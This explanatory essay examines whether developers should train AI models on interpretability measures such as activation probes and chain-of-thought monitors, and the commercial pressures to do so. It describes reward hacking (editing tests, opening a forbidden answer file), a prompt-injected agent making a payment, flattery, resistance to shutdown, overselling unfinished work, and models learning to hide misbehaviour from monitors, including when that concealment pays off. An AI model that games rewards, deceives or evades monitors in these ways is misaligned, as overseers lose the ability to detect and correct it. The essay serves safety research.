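# Training AI systems on interpretability measures: the pressures, the risks and the safeguards

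## What an interpretability measure is and how it can enter training

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers have built tools that assess the reasoning or internal state of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. An interpretability measure is the result one of these tools produces, for example a score for how strongly the network's internal numbers indicate deception, or a verdict on the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers mostly use these measures to check a model for faults that its answers alone may not reveal.

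A developer can also train on a measure by letting it affect the loss, the reward or the updates to the model. If a reading indicates that the model is making things up, training can penalise that reading. The model may then stop making things up, or it may continue in a way that the measure no longer detects, which researchers call obfuscation. Because of this risk, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named training on such measures "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites this label before it tests the technique on a small model.

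### Readings from activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of computation to produce the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They run into the billions (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*), and nobody can read them by eye. But they carry information, because to predict text well, a model has to keep track of what the text depends on, such as its topic or whether a claim is true. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model can internally track a concept that it cannot accurately put into words.

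A probe is a small classifier that reads one concept from activations. In its simplest form it computes

p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation at one token and one layer, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is an offset, and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels and fit w and b to them. The model itself does not change.

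The running example below is a probe for made-up facts from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). When a user asks for a summary of a court case, the probe scores every token of the answer as it appears, and high scores should fall on invented names, dates and citations. In one legal text, the probe also flagged "at his residence in San Diego", a fabricated detail that was not a name. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning that given one fabricated and one genuine item, it scores the fabricated one higher 87% of the time. The best-known alternative, which samples several answers and checks how far their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

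A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance. They call each entry a feature and work out what it stands for from the passages where it is active. One feature might respond to mentions of bridges, another to apologies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* (2026), but acknowledges in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that interpreting their output still takes a trained researcher.

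Interpreter models try to remove that step by describing activations in words. One kind, the activation oracle, is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the target model is run on a film review, and three of the resulting activations are inserted into a prompt that asks the oracle, "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never receives the review. In a harder test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

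Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in text without being asked a question. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close match. When the method was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a rhyming couplet, the description gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model had written the word.

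### Readings from written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Suppose an AI agent is comparing hotel prices for a user and opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send a payment. The agent's reasoning may then include a line such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", an example from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and can flag that line before the payment goes out.

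A model's monitorability is how well an observer can infer relevant facts about its behaviour from what they can observe of the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) approximates two aspects of monitorability, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning that leads to the answer.

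A model's written reasoning is part of its output, while its activations exist only inside the computation and take a probe or some other instrument to read. The model produces its chain of thought token by token, using the same weights that produce the answer, and takes that text back in as input. Korbak and colleagues argue that when reasoning models are rewarded only for the final answer, the chain of thought is free to take whatever form helps, much like activations. They also argue that on hard enough problems a model of the standard design has to write down some of its reasoning, because long sequences of dependent steps do not fit inside the computation for a single token.

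However, the chain of thought is exposed to training pressure because it is an output. Training final answers to look agreeable can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their ratings. A developer who rewards short, tidy or inoffensive reasoning is also shaping the text that the monitor reads, perhaps without thinking of this as training on an interpretability measure.

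### The training objective

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model did on a training example. In ordinary language modelling, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text, so a higher probability means a smaller loss.

For each weight in the network, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. Training lowers the loss by moving each weight slightly in the opposite direction. The training procedure computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every operation that produced it, so each operation's output must vary smoothly with its input.

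In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score instead of a worked example. The model writes an answer, a grader (a test suite, a person or another model) returns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. No gradient passes through the grader. The model may engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend, such as by editing the tests instead of fixing the program.

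A KL penalty is a training term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model, usually the same model before training began. It grows as the two models' probabilities for the next token diverge. Obeso and colleagues built a more accurate version of their probe that required small additions to the model's weights, and they used a KL penalty to keep the model's answers nearly unchanged. Because the penalty compares outputs, it does not directly restrain activations.

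With these pieces, the simplest objective that includes an interpretability measure is

total loss = task loss + λ · p(h)

Wehner and Fritz used this form to reduce toxic language in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The task loss keeps the model learning from its text. The activations h are an average over tokens at the model's twentieth layer, and p(h) is the probability of toxicity that a probe computes from them. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. At zero the probe has no influence, and the larger λ becomes, the more task performance training will give up for a lower reading; Wehner and Fritz settled on 1. They kept w and b fixed throughout, which makes this a frozen probe, one that training does not update. (Developers can go further and run a frozen probe on a frozen copy of the model.)

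The gradient of the penalty with respect to h is λ · p(1 − p) · w. The penalty therefore pushes activations against w, the direction the probe associates with toxicity, and contains no other information about whether the text is toxic. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) drops the task loss and combines a probe term with β times a KL penalty computed on ordinary instructions. Only the probe term then pushes the model to change, and β controls how strongly the KL penalty preserves the model's other behaviour.

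### Six uses, from the most direct to the least

Putting a probe in the loss is one of several ways to use a model's internals in training. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists the main ones in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*: differentiating through a probe, adding its score to a reward, and altering activations while the model learns. Developers can also use a measure before training, after it or between runs. The probe for made-up facts could be used in any of these ways.

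**A gradient through the probe.** The developer averages the probe's scores over an answer and adds the result to the loss, as in the formula above. Training then adjusts every weight that contributed to a high score in the direction that would lower the score. This works for probes because they read numbers that vary smoothly. A monitor's verdict on written reasoning depends on discrete tokens the model has sampled, so in practice it enters training through the reward or a preference label.

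**A probe's score can be part of the reward** for each answer the model writes. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used this method to target made-up facts. They rewarded a model for retracting or correcting doubtful claims, and ran the reward probes on the activations of the original model instead of the one in training. Scores can also be used to choose which answers the model is trained to prefer. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses to each prompt and trained the model to favour the one with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. For made-up facts, the preferred answer would be the one the probe flagged least.

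**Steering or ablating a concept during training.** Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, and ablating removes one. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) derives a "hallucination" direction by comparing a model's activations when it makes things up with its activations when it does not. To keep a model from learning to fabricate, the researchers added this direction while training on data that would otherwise have taught it to. They compare the method to a vaccine, because the added direction already provides the shift and training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. The measure supplies a direction for the model's computation, and the loss has no term that rewards a lower reading.

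A developer can use the probe to **filter training data**, dropping examples likely to teach fabrication. Anthropic did a version of this with its hallucination direction on a large set of real conversations. It found that responses to underspecified questions promoted hallucination, and it used the method to find some examples that a language model judge had missed.

**Choosing among checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They can ask each copy the same questions, count how often the probe fires and release the copy with the lowest count. Selection means using a measure to choose among trained models or checkpoints without putting it in the training objective. Korbak and colleagues similarly propose that a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint if the monitorability of a model's written reasoning has declined.

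**Monitoring only.** Developers run the probe on the finished model and leave the weights unchanged. Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold and substituted an admission of ignorance. On a benchmark of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B without the monitor attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the attempted questions, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Google has nonetheless used probes in production, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which credits an internal team with deploying them.

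Using a measure in gradients, rewards or steering counts as training on it. Filtering is a borderline case, because the measure decides which examples produce updates but need not score the model being trained. Monitoring can also gradually become a form of selection. Korbak and colleagues note that if developers use a monitor to find and patch faults in their training environments, they may put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought from one run to the next.

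### Goodhart's law and the gap between a reading and its object

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the best-known version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

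The law applies to interpretability measures because each is a proxy for something the developer cannot observe directly. In the running example, the developer wants a model that does not invent facts. The probe learned from labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced with the help of web search. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors the labelling caught 80.6% of them while wrongly flagging 15.8% of the unaltered items. The probe reproduces those labels imperfectly. Even the more accurate version finds only about 70% of the fabricated items in long answers at a false alarm rate of 10% on genuine ones. It can also miss a whole class of error, because a sentence that describes a meeting between two real people who never met may contain no invented item.

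Other readings can also be wrong or incomplete. Anthropic reports that its natural language autoencoders sometimes describe phrases that were not in the input. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activations for a concept could leave an oracle with a blind spot for that concept. A chain of thought can omit parts of the model's reasoning.

A monitor with these faults is merely inaccurate, whereas training on the monitor's score favours any change that exploits them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four ways in which this happens, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all four have a counterpart in the probe for made-up facts:

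- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. Among answers with the lowest scores, some contain no fabrication and some contain fabrication that the probe missed.
- Extremal: optimisation moves the system outside the range where the correlation held. Activations drift away from those on which researchers fitted the probe, and its scores lose their meaning.
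- Causal: an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. Training shifts activations along w, and the invented citations stay in the text.
- Adversarial: an agent with aims of its own manipulates the proxy. A model capable of this would keep the reading low in order to go on doing what the developer meant to stop.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. In what they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further stops helping. In the strong form it does harm, which is more likely when very large discrepancies are relatively common. For a probe, much therefore depends on whether training can reach activations where the score is low but the fabrication remains. To check this, a developer needs a held-out measure, one not used in training, because training lowers the probe's score whether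 or not the fabrication remains.

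## Why developers would train on these measures despite the warnings

A developer may want to train on a probe despite knowing that training lowers the probe's score whether or not the model improves. Some reasons are technical, because these measures supply information that ordinary rewards lack. Others come from release schedules, customers and investors.

### A cheap signal where no program can check the answer

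In reinforcement learning, a test suite can grade code, and developers can check answers to many mathematics problems against known solutions. A biography or a legal summary has no test suite or known solution, so a person or a model with web search has to look up the claims to find out whether any are invented.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explained how using a probe saved the company money and time. Goodfire paid once for Gemini 2.5, a Google model, to check a set of answers against the web, then trained a probe on the resulting labels. Calling Gemini for every reward would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each call would have taken several seconds. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises a cost per intervention about 90 times lower than that of a language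 model judge.

Some questions about a model have no answer key, however much a developer spends. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda gives two examples: whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was training or watching it. A grader that sees only the output gives the same reward either way. The model's activations might reveal the difference, and Nanda thinks using them could make some goals much easier to specify.

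Goodfire's later work targets this kind of problem. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a November 2026 TIME article by Booth, describes a test in which researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary rewards, the models learned to open it almost every time. The researchers then used a probe to penalise reward hacking, and Goodfire says that its technique sharply reduces the tendency to cheat. A simple log of opened files could also have caught the cheating, so the result is easy to check, but the test doesn't show how well the probe would work where no log exists. The models were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, the leading laboratories' most capable models.

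### More detail than a single reward

Suppose a model writes 600 words and invents one citation. If the grader returns one number for the whole answer, training makes all 600 words less likely, including the accurate ones, and the model needs many more examples to learn which part was wrong. A probe scores every token, so the developer can penalize the citation specifically. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that he was surprised how little Goodfire's hallucination training harmed the model's other abilities. He suggested that the model had learned more easily because the scores were continuous, well calibrated and applied to short stretches of text.

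McGrath sets out a larger ambition in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026. He argues that an expert's written comments contain far more information than a score or a preference between two answers, and that training currently discards most of it. He wants to use interpretability to turn such comments into changes to particular parts of a model, a programme he calls intentional design.

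The essay's example is a model that trains on arithmetic solutions written in the voice of a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, McGrath uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at token t, f the direction of a feature, and a the strength with which that feature is active at that token. The feature's share of the lesson is then

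attribution = average over tokens of a(t) · (f · g(t))

The product f · g measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction, and the factor a gives more weight to tokens where the feature is active. The result is a list of labelled features, such as arithmetic or pirate speech, showing how strongly the text would affect each one. Someone who had complained about the pirate voice could keep the arithmetic and leave out the rest. In practice, McGrath expects a language model given written principles to make these choices for every training example.

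McGrath writes that deleting the unwanted part of the gradient does not work, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns it through other components. He says other algorithms succeed, but does not describe them in the essay. He also acknowledges that current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours, and that features may change their meaning during training.

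Developers still have a commercial reason to train on these measures. McGrath describes present practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again. If they could correct what a model learns during training, they would need fewer repeats of a very expensive process. Critics point out that guess-and-check gives some assurance that nobody has optimised the model's internals to look good.

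### A failed audit, and reasoning that customers can read

In 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that many people complained. The company's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off". *On optimism for interpretability*, a July 2025 essay by Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that better tools might have let OpenAI trace this vague unease to specific changes in the model and fix them.

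A developer in that position has little time, and finding the data that caused the fault and retraining may delay the release. If a probe detected the fault, the developer can instead penalise the probe's score in a short additional run and bring it under the release threshold. But the developer can then no longer rely on the probe to tell whether the model has been repaired or has merely stopped setting it off. The ChatGPT case supports only part of this account. OpenAI went ahead despite a warning, but nothing in Ho's essay suggests that it trained on the warning.

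Customers can create a milder form of pressure. Booth compares a chain of thought to the scrap paper on which a student works through a problem, which only has to help the student. But a company that displays the reasoning in its product has reason to want full sentences in the customer's own language, without false starts or rude asides. It could reward those qualities purely as a product decision. This motive is inferred more from how such products work than from anything developers have announced.

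### What investors paid for

Goodfire's main business is selling interpretability, so its funding gives some idea of what investors expect the field to produce. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Menlo Ventures led the company's first large round less than a year after its founding, and that Anthropic also invested. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

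On 5 February 2026 Goodfire announced a further $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and published the intentional design essay the same day. The funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, calls intentional design the first pillar of Goodfire's work and scientific discovery the second. For example, Goodfire has studied a biological model to find new markers for Alzheimer's disease.

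Investors saw an opportunity in giving companies more control over models. Salesforce Ventures' *AI Needs Interpretability* (2026) cites a UBS survey of 130 technology executives in which unclear return on investment was the most common obstacle to adopting AI. The firm attributes much of this to companies' inability to make models behave consistently, and expects Goodfire's tools to guide training and fine-tuning for "enterprises and model labs alike". The press release in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) quotes a partner at B Capital, which led the funding round, on the ability to "steer what models learn". The release also describes Goodfire as one of the new laboratories pursuing approaches to training that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have neglected.

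These documents are promotional, but they show what the company has to deliver. An interpretability tool that only reports a fault leaves the customer to fix it, and a customer who worries about returns will pay more readily for a better model than for a report of its faults. Goodfire's prices reflect this aim of improving models. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that its contracts start in the seven figures. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives a price of $1,000 per user per month for Goodfire's Silico platform. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as a workspace for training and debugging models.

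Balsam also identified an incentive for Goodfire to preserve monitorability, because the company sells monitors that run while a model is in use, and training methods that destroyed monitorability would make those monitors useless. This incentive should make Goodfire careful about damage it can detect, but it offers less protection against damage that appears only after a customer has paid, or that affects measures Goodfire doesn't sell.

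### Are frontier laboratories the intended customers?

The February essay drew immediate criticism. The discussion thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability* opens with the accusation that Goodfire had adopted the forbidden technique. One participant thought that choosing among parts of a gradient might be fundamentally different from penalising a probe. Another replied that this approach would help only if the developer could correctly interpret every part, because training pressure would otherwise move into the parts that nobody understands.

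Much of the dispute was about business. One commenter on Nanda's post took the criticism to be that Goodfire planned to be paid to help frontier companies use internals in training. If that was the plan, the commenter agreed with the critics, because it would spoil interpretability as an independent test of alignment. Another could not see how investors would recover more than $1.2 billion from anything except frontier training. Goodfire's announcement gives these critics some support, since in it the company invites partnerships with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems".

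Nanda thought that selling training methods to frontier laboratories would be a bad plan because there are only about five possible customers. The hard parts are fitting a method into a laboratory's infrastructure and finding the recipe that suits its model, and an outside company can do neither. A laboratory also would not pay much more than it would cost to rediscover the method, which he put at no more than $25 million. He would rather sell to the many companies that adapt open models. From conversations with Goodfire, he was fairly sure that frontier training was not its main plan.

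McGrath gave critics a similar argument. He said it was highly unlikely that leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's primary customers, because a buyer that wanted exclusive use of a technique could dictate terms and would have strong reason to build it itself. But he would not rule out selling to them. He said Goodfire might want to offer them monitors, and that a training technique that had passed demanding tests would be worthless if nobody used it where it mattered.

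McGrath and Balsam also reject immediate use. On the podcast, McGrath said that developers "should not use this on a frontier model" at the current level of understanding. He would first want serious audits showing that investigators could find problems at least as well as before. Balsam advised against using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and said Goodfire was focusing on faults such as hallucination, where the stakes are low and researchers can measure the result carefully.

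By November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times after OpenAI's models caused security breaches that summer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or finding some other commercial arrangement. The two sides did not agree on a sale, partly because Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold technology to several AI developers.

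The proposed price was at least 200 times Nanda's ceiling, but he was estimating the value of a technique, while OpenAI would have acquired a whole company and its staff. The management's reasoning is harder to reconcile with the earlier denials. If sales to several AI developers are the reason to turn down $5 billion, then AI developers are important customers, whether or not they are all frontier laboratories. It is still unclear what Goodfire would sell them. Its announced work with OpenAI is a form of monitoring, and neither news report describes a contract to put probe scores into a frontier model's reward.

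### Who has to prove that the method is safe?

In another reply to Nanda's post, a commenter predicted that laboratories would use any technique that significantly helped capabilities or deployment until somebody showed that it caused obfuscation. Suppose a company offers a detector that reads activations and appears to stop reward hacking when a laboratory trains on it, but nobody has a trusted held-out measure of whether the model still cheats. In the commenter's view, the laboratory would use the method by default, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

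Nanda answered that the missing evidence would be easy to obtain. Even if Goodfire never checked for obfuscation, someone else could, and he would probably assign the project to a junior researcher. But he added that besides showing obfuscation, critics would have to show either that the technique had failed at its purpose or that the damaged measure was important. He thinks importance is hard to show for activations at present, because developers have shown little practical use for them beyond probes that detect misuse. A chain of thought is easy to read and plainly useful, which made it easier to argue for not training on it.

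His answer assumes that outsiders can reproduce what a developer did. McGrath has said that Goodfire withholds some of its intentional design work, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it can retreat if a technique proves dangerous. A frontier laboratory would have at least as much reason for secrecy. An independent researcher can test the published version of a method on a small open model, but this differs from testing the system that people use. In the short term, Nanda's second condition also favours those who use the method, because a measure that few people rely on seems a minor loss, even if it would have become valuable later.

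Nanda was calm mainly because the engineering would be difficult. Frontier laboratories train models with highly optimised software, and he described changing it to use model internals as a "massive pain". He therefore expected them to make the change only if it brought major gains and had strong internal support, and said he would be very surprised to see it happen soon.

Others disputed this. One commenter proposed simply adding the probe's score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying". A laboratory would have to apply the probe while the model was writing, or process each finished answer a second time, and he thought teams would resist any extra complication in an expensive training run. In a further reply, a commenter estimated that the work would take a few days at most, arguing that a probe uses almost no memory or computing power and would not be hard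 to retrain during the run.

The low estimate is persuasive for methods that add a probe's score to the reward. A commenter pointed out that laboratories have long trained with reward models, many of which compute their score by applying a simple linear layer to a network's final activations, much as a probe does. The machinery is therefore familiar, although a conventional reward model predicts human preferences and does not read the internal state of the model being trained. Nanda's objection is stronger for methods that send gradients through a probe or alter activations during training. Those methods require changes to the training computation, and nobody in the exchange gave a measurement of how much work the changes take. Engineering effort may therefore lead laboratories to add a probe's score to the reward, but it is unlikely to deter a laboratory that expects a large benefit.

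### Documented use and conjecture

Laboratories already use models' internals to monitor them. Google has probes in production, and Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails, which flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Nanda writes that interpretability has only recently begun to appear in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases, and he considers its role there experimental.

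Research on training with internals is also well documented. Nanda, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI have all worked on it. People concerned about safety were studying these methods before Goodfire built a business around them, which explains why Nanda is impatient with the idea that the whole subject is taboo.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire comes closer to frontier training. Under a programme of embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026, Goodfire's researchers work inside the company and have access to models' internal signals during training. They look for known risks and unusual behaviour that other monitoring may miss, which IT之家 describes as model forensics. They report mainly to OpenAI's own research teams, which use the findings to make models safer. Those teams may well change the next training run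 in response, so the measures can influence later models indirectly, without being part of the training objective.

The claim that a frontier laboratory has put activation readings into the loss or reward of a released model is still conjecture. Nanda's scepticism is informed, since he works at Google DeepMind, but it is one researcher's expectation and not a statement of his employer's policy. The commenter who raised the burden of proof went further about the chain of thought, saying that Anthropic had originally optimised against it. The commenter added that OpenAI still does so through deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules, without showing that this avoids obfuscation. Both descriptions come from a critic, not from the laboratories.

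### An illustration with two developers

Competition is the usual explanation for why a developer might use a method it knows is harmful. An example with invented numbers shows how much competition explains. Developers A and B each decide whether to train on a measure. A developer that trains raises its own result by 3, perhaps through an earlier release, but lowers both developers' results by 2, because customers and regulators lose some trust in every company's readings. Each cell in the table gives A's result, then B's.

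| | B abstains | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A trains** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A developer that trains on the measures gains 3 but causes damage of 4, split equally between A and B. Training therefore leaves A better off by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both train and end up at −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had trained.

If the developer that trains bears the whole loss of 4, training yields 3 − 4 = −1 whatever the other developer does, and a developer that abstains loses nothing. This case is closer to what happens when a company spoils a probe that only it uses. A rational developer that sees the full loss abstains, even if its rival is determined to train, so competition alone does not explain why a developer would train in this case.

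A developer that would not train if damage were certain may still do so if it is unsure. If it thinks that damage will occur with probability p, it expects 3 − 4p from training, which is positive as long as p is below 75%. A developer that puts the risk at 50% expects to gain 1, but ends at −1 if the damage occurs. Delay can also make training seem worthwhile. A manager who gives next year's losses half the weight of this year's gains counts the loss of 4 as 2 and goes ahead. The burden-of-proof argument also favors training, because a laboratory that ignores any harm nobody has demonstrated is in effect setting p to zero.

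Competition still matters because it can raise the gain from training. If an early release were worth 5 in a close race, training would be worthwhile even for a developer that bore the full loss of 4. Some evidence suggests that leading laboratories reason about safety commitments this way. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change does not concern probes or written reasoning, but it makes a precaution that puts a developer at a disadvantage depend on how close the nearest rival is. Giving up a useful training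 signal to keep a measure reliable is also such a precaution, and outsiders would find it much harder to observe than a pause.

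## The case against, premise by premise

The advice to keep interpretability measures out of training goes back to June 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has the list on its website. In item 27, he writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He expects that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" would produce some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

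In the two preceding items, he argues that researchers do not know what goes on inside large networks, and that discovering a moderately capable system's plan to kill them would not tell them how to build a stronger system without such a plan. The obvious next step would be to train the plan away, and in item 27 he explains why he expects that to fail.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the list "important and well worth reading" on 8 June 2022, though he disagreed with plenty of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls internal speculation in 2023 that training bad thoughts out of a chain of thought would only disguise them. In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both remarks in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and turned the argument into a rule. A model produces an output X by a method M, and a developer analyses M with a technique T. The developer may train on X,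 but never on M or T, because the developer relies on T to find out whether the model is misbehaving.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than this rule. He predicts a mixture of real improvement and concealment but gives no proportions, so the improvement could be worth having in some cases. Mowshowitz says never. He also counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model as pressure on the monitor, which would cover filtering data and repairing a faulty training environment. But he then calls this pressure precious and tells developers to use it wisely, which seems to allow limited use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, is milder in its January 2026 issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. It advises developers to prefer, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to look nice.

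The argument behind all three versions has four premises:

1. The measure is imperfect, so some unwanted behaviour does not show in the reading.
2. Optimisation finds the gap between the reading and the behaviour.
3. The gap hides what the developer most needs to know.
4. The developer will need the measure later and cannot replace it.

### The measure is imperfect

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The more accurate probe for made-up facts still misses about 30% of them. Steven Byrnes allows an exception for tools good enough to detect every problematic thought, but he thinks we are unlikely to get them.

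The dispute is over how much the premise proves. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda warns of an "isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard applied to one proposal but not to its rivals. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, human raters and AI judges reward chatbot answers that look good, and some of those are bad. Developers accept imperfect rewards for answers, avoid them for the chain of thought and mostly ignore activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the lines there.

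*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, adds that training on such stand-ins has worked fairly well so far. It describes current models as helpful and honest in most contexts, with important exceptions such as reward hacking and overselling unfinished work.

Critics have answered Nanda in two incompatible ways. The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts the comparison and condemns both practices. According to the April essay, he considers training on human ratings uniquely terrible because it solves the visible problems while rewarding bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but accepting it means rejecting the way every major chatbot is made.

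Bronson Schoen, the commenter on Nanda's post who raised the burden of proof, rejects the comparison. He says the developer needs a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought that led to it, and one who trains on the chain of thought can, at least in theory, check the activations. One who trains on the activations has nothing further upstream to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears, the obvious possibility is that the activations now conceal it.

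Schoen explains in his reply why the same imperfection could be tolerable in a judge of answers and dangerous in a probe. His objection to training on activations depends on the fourth premise, that there is no other check, so the first premise alone gives the case little support.

### Optimisation finds the gap

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, does not look for gaps. It tends to make whatever change lowers the loss most easily. A model with a high reading can lower it by dropping the unwanted behaviour, which costs it some reward R. It can also keep the behaviour and change the signal, which costs it some performance S. Roughly, training favours obfuscation when

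S < R

Nanda makes much the same comparison in words. If a model can do well on a task only by breaking the measure, the measure has to be very robust. If the model has an acceptable alternative, Nanda sets a much lower bar: the measure "only needs to be more robust than that alternative is dispreferred". Suppose a programming task has an honest solution that earns almost as much reward as cheating. R is then small, and a mediocre probe may be enough to steer the model towards the honest solution. If the task has no honest solution, the model loses the whole reward by not cheating, so almost any way of disguising the cheating is worthwhile.

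This is why Nanda expects the methods to work best when they influence which of several lessons a model learns from its training. McGrath's pirate example is a less favorable case because the text itself rewards the unwanted lesson.

The size of S depends on how shallow the measured feature is. A simple probe reads only one direction in an activation. If the model can carry the same information in another direction and work just as well, S is close to zero. If the behaviour depends on what is measured, the model cannot change the signal without disrupting the behaviour. For example, a system may resist being switched off because it cannot pursue its goals once it is off. This resistance follows from almost any goal, so it is deeply rooted, but the feature that a probe associates with it may be easy to move. A penalty on that feature would probably fail to remove the resistance. A penalty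 is much more likely to work on a superficial habit that a developer catches early, with a measure tied to how the model computes.

Written reasoning can be deep or shallow in this sense. The steps are deep when a task is so hard that a model can't do it without writing them down. But a model can often change its wording and still do the task equally well, so a penalty on suspicious phrases puts pressure on the wording, which is the shallow part.

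Supporters of training on a measure therefore need a reason to think that the feature is harder to change than the misbehaviour. It is reasonable to ask for one, but few proposals give it. Critics have to make a similar case, because "optimisation finds the gap" assumes that S is small or that training will continue until the model finds an easy disguise. Mowshowitz makes the second assumption. He grants that fooling a monitor is harder to learn than behaving well, and expects a model to learn it only after much more training. The evidence favours the critics on whether this can happen at all, since experiments summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* show that training against a monitor can make a model hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

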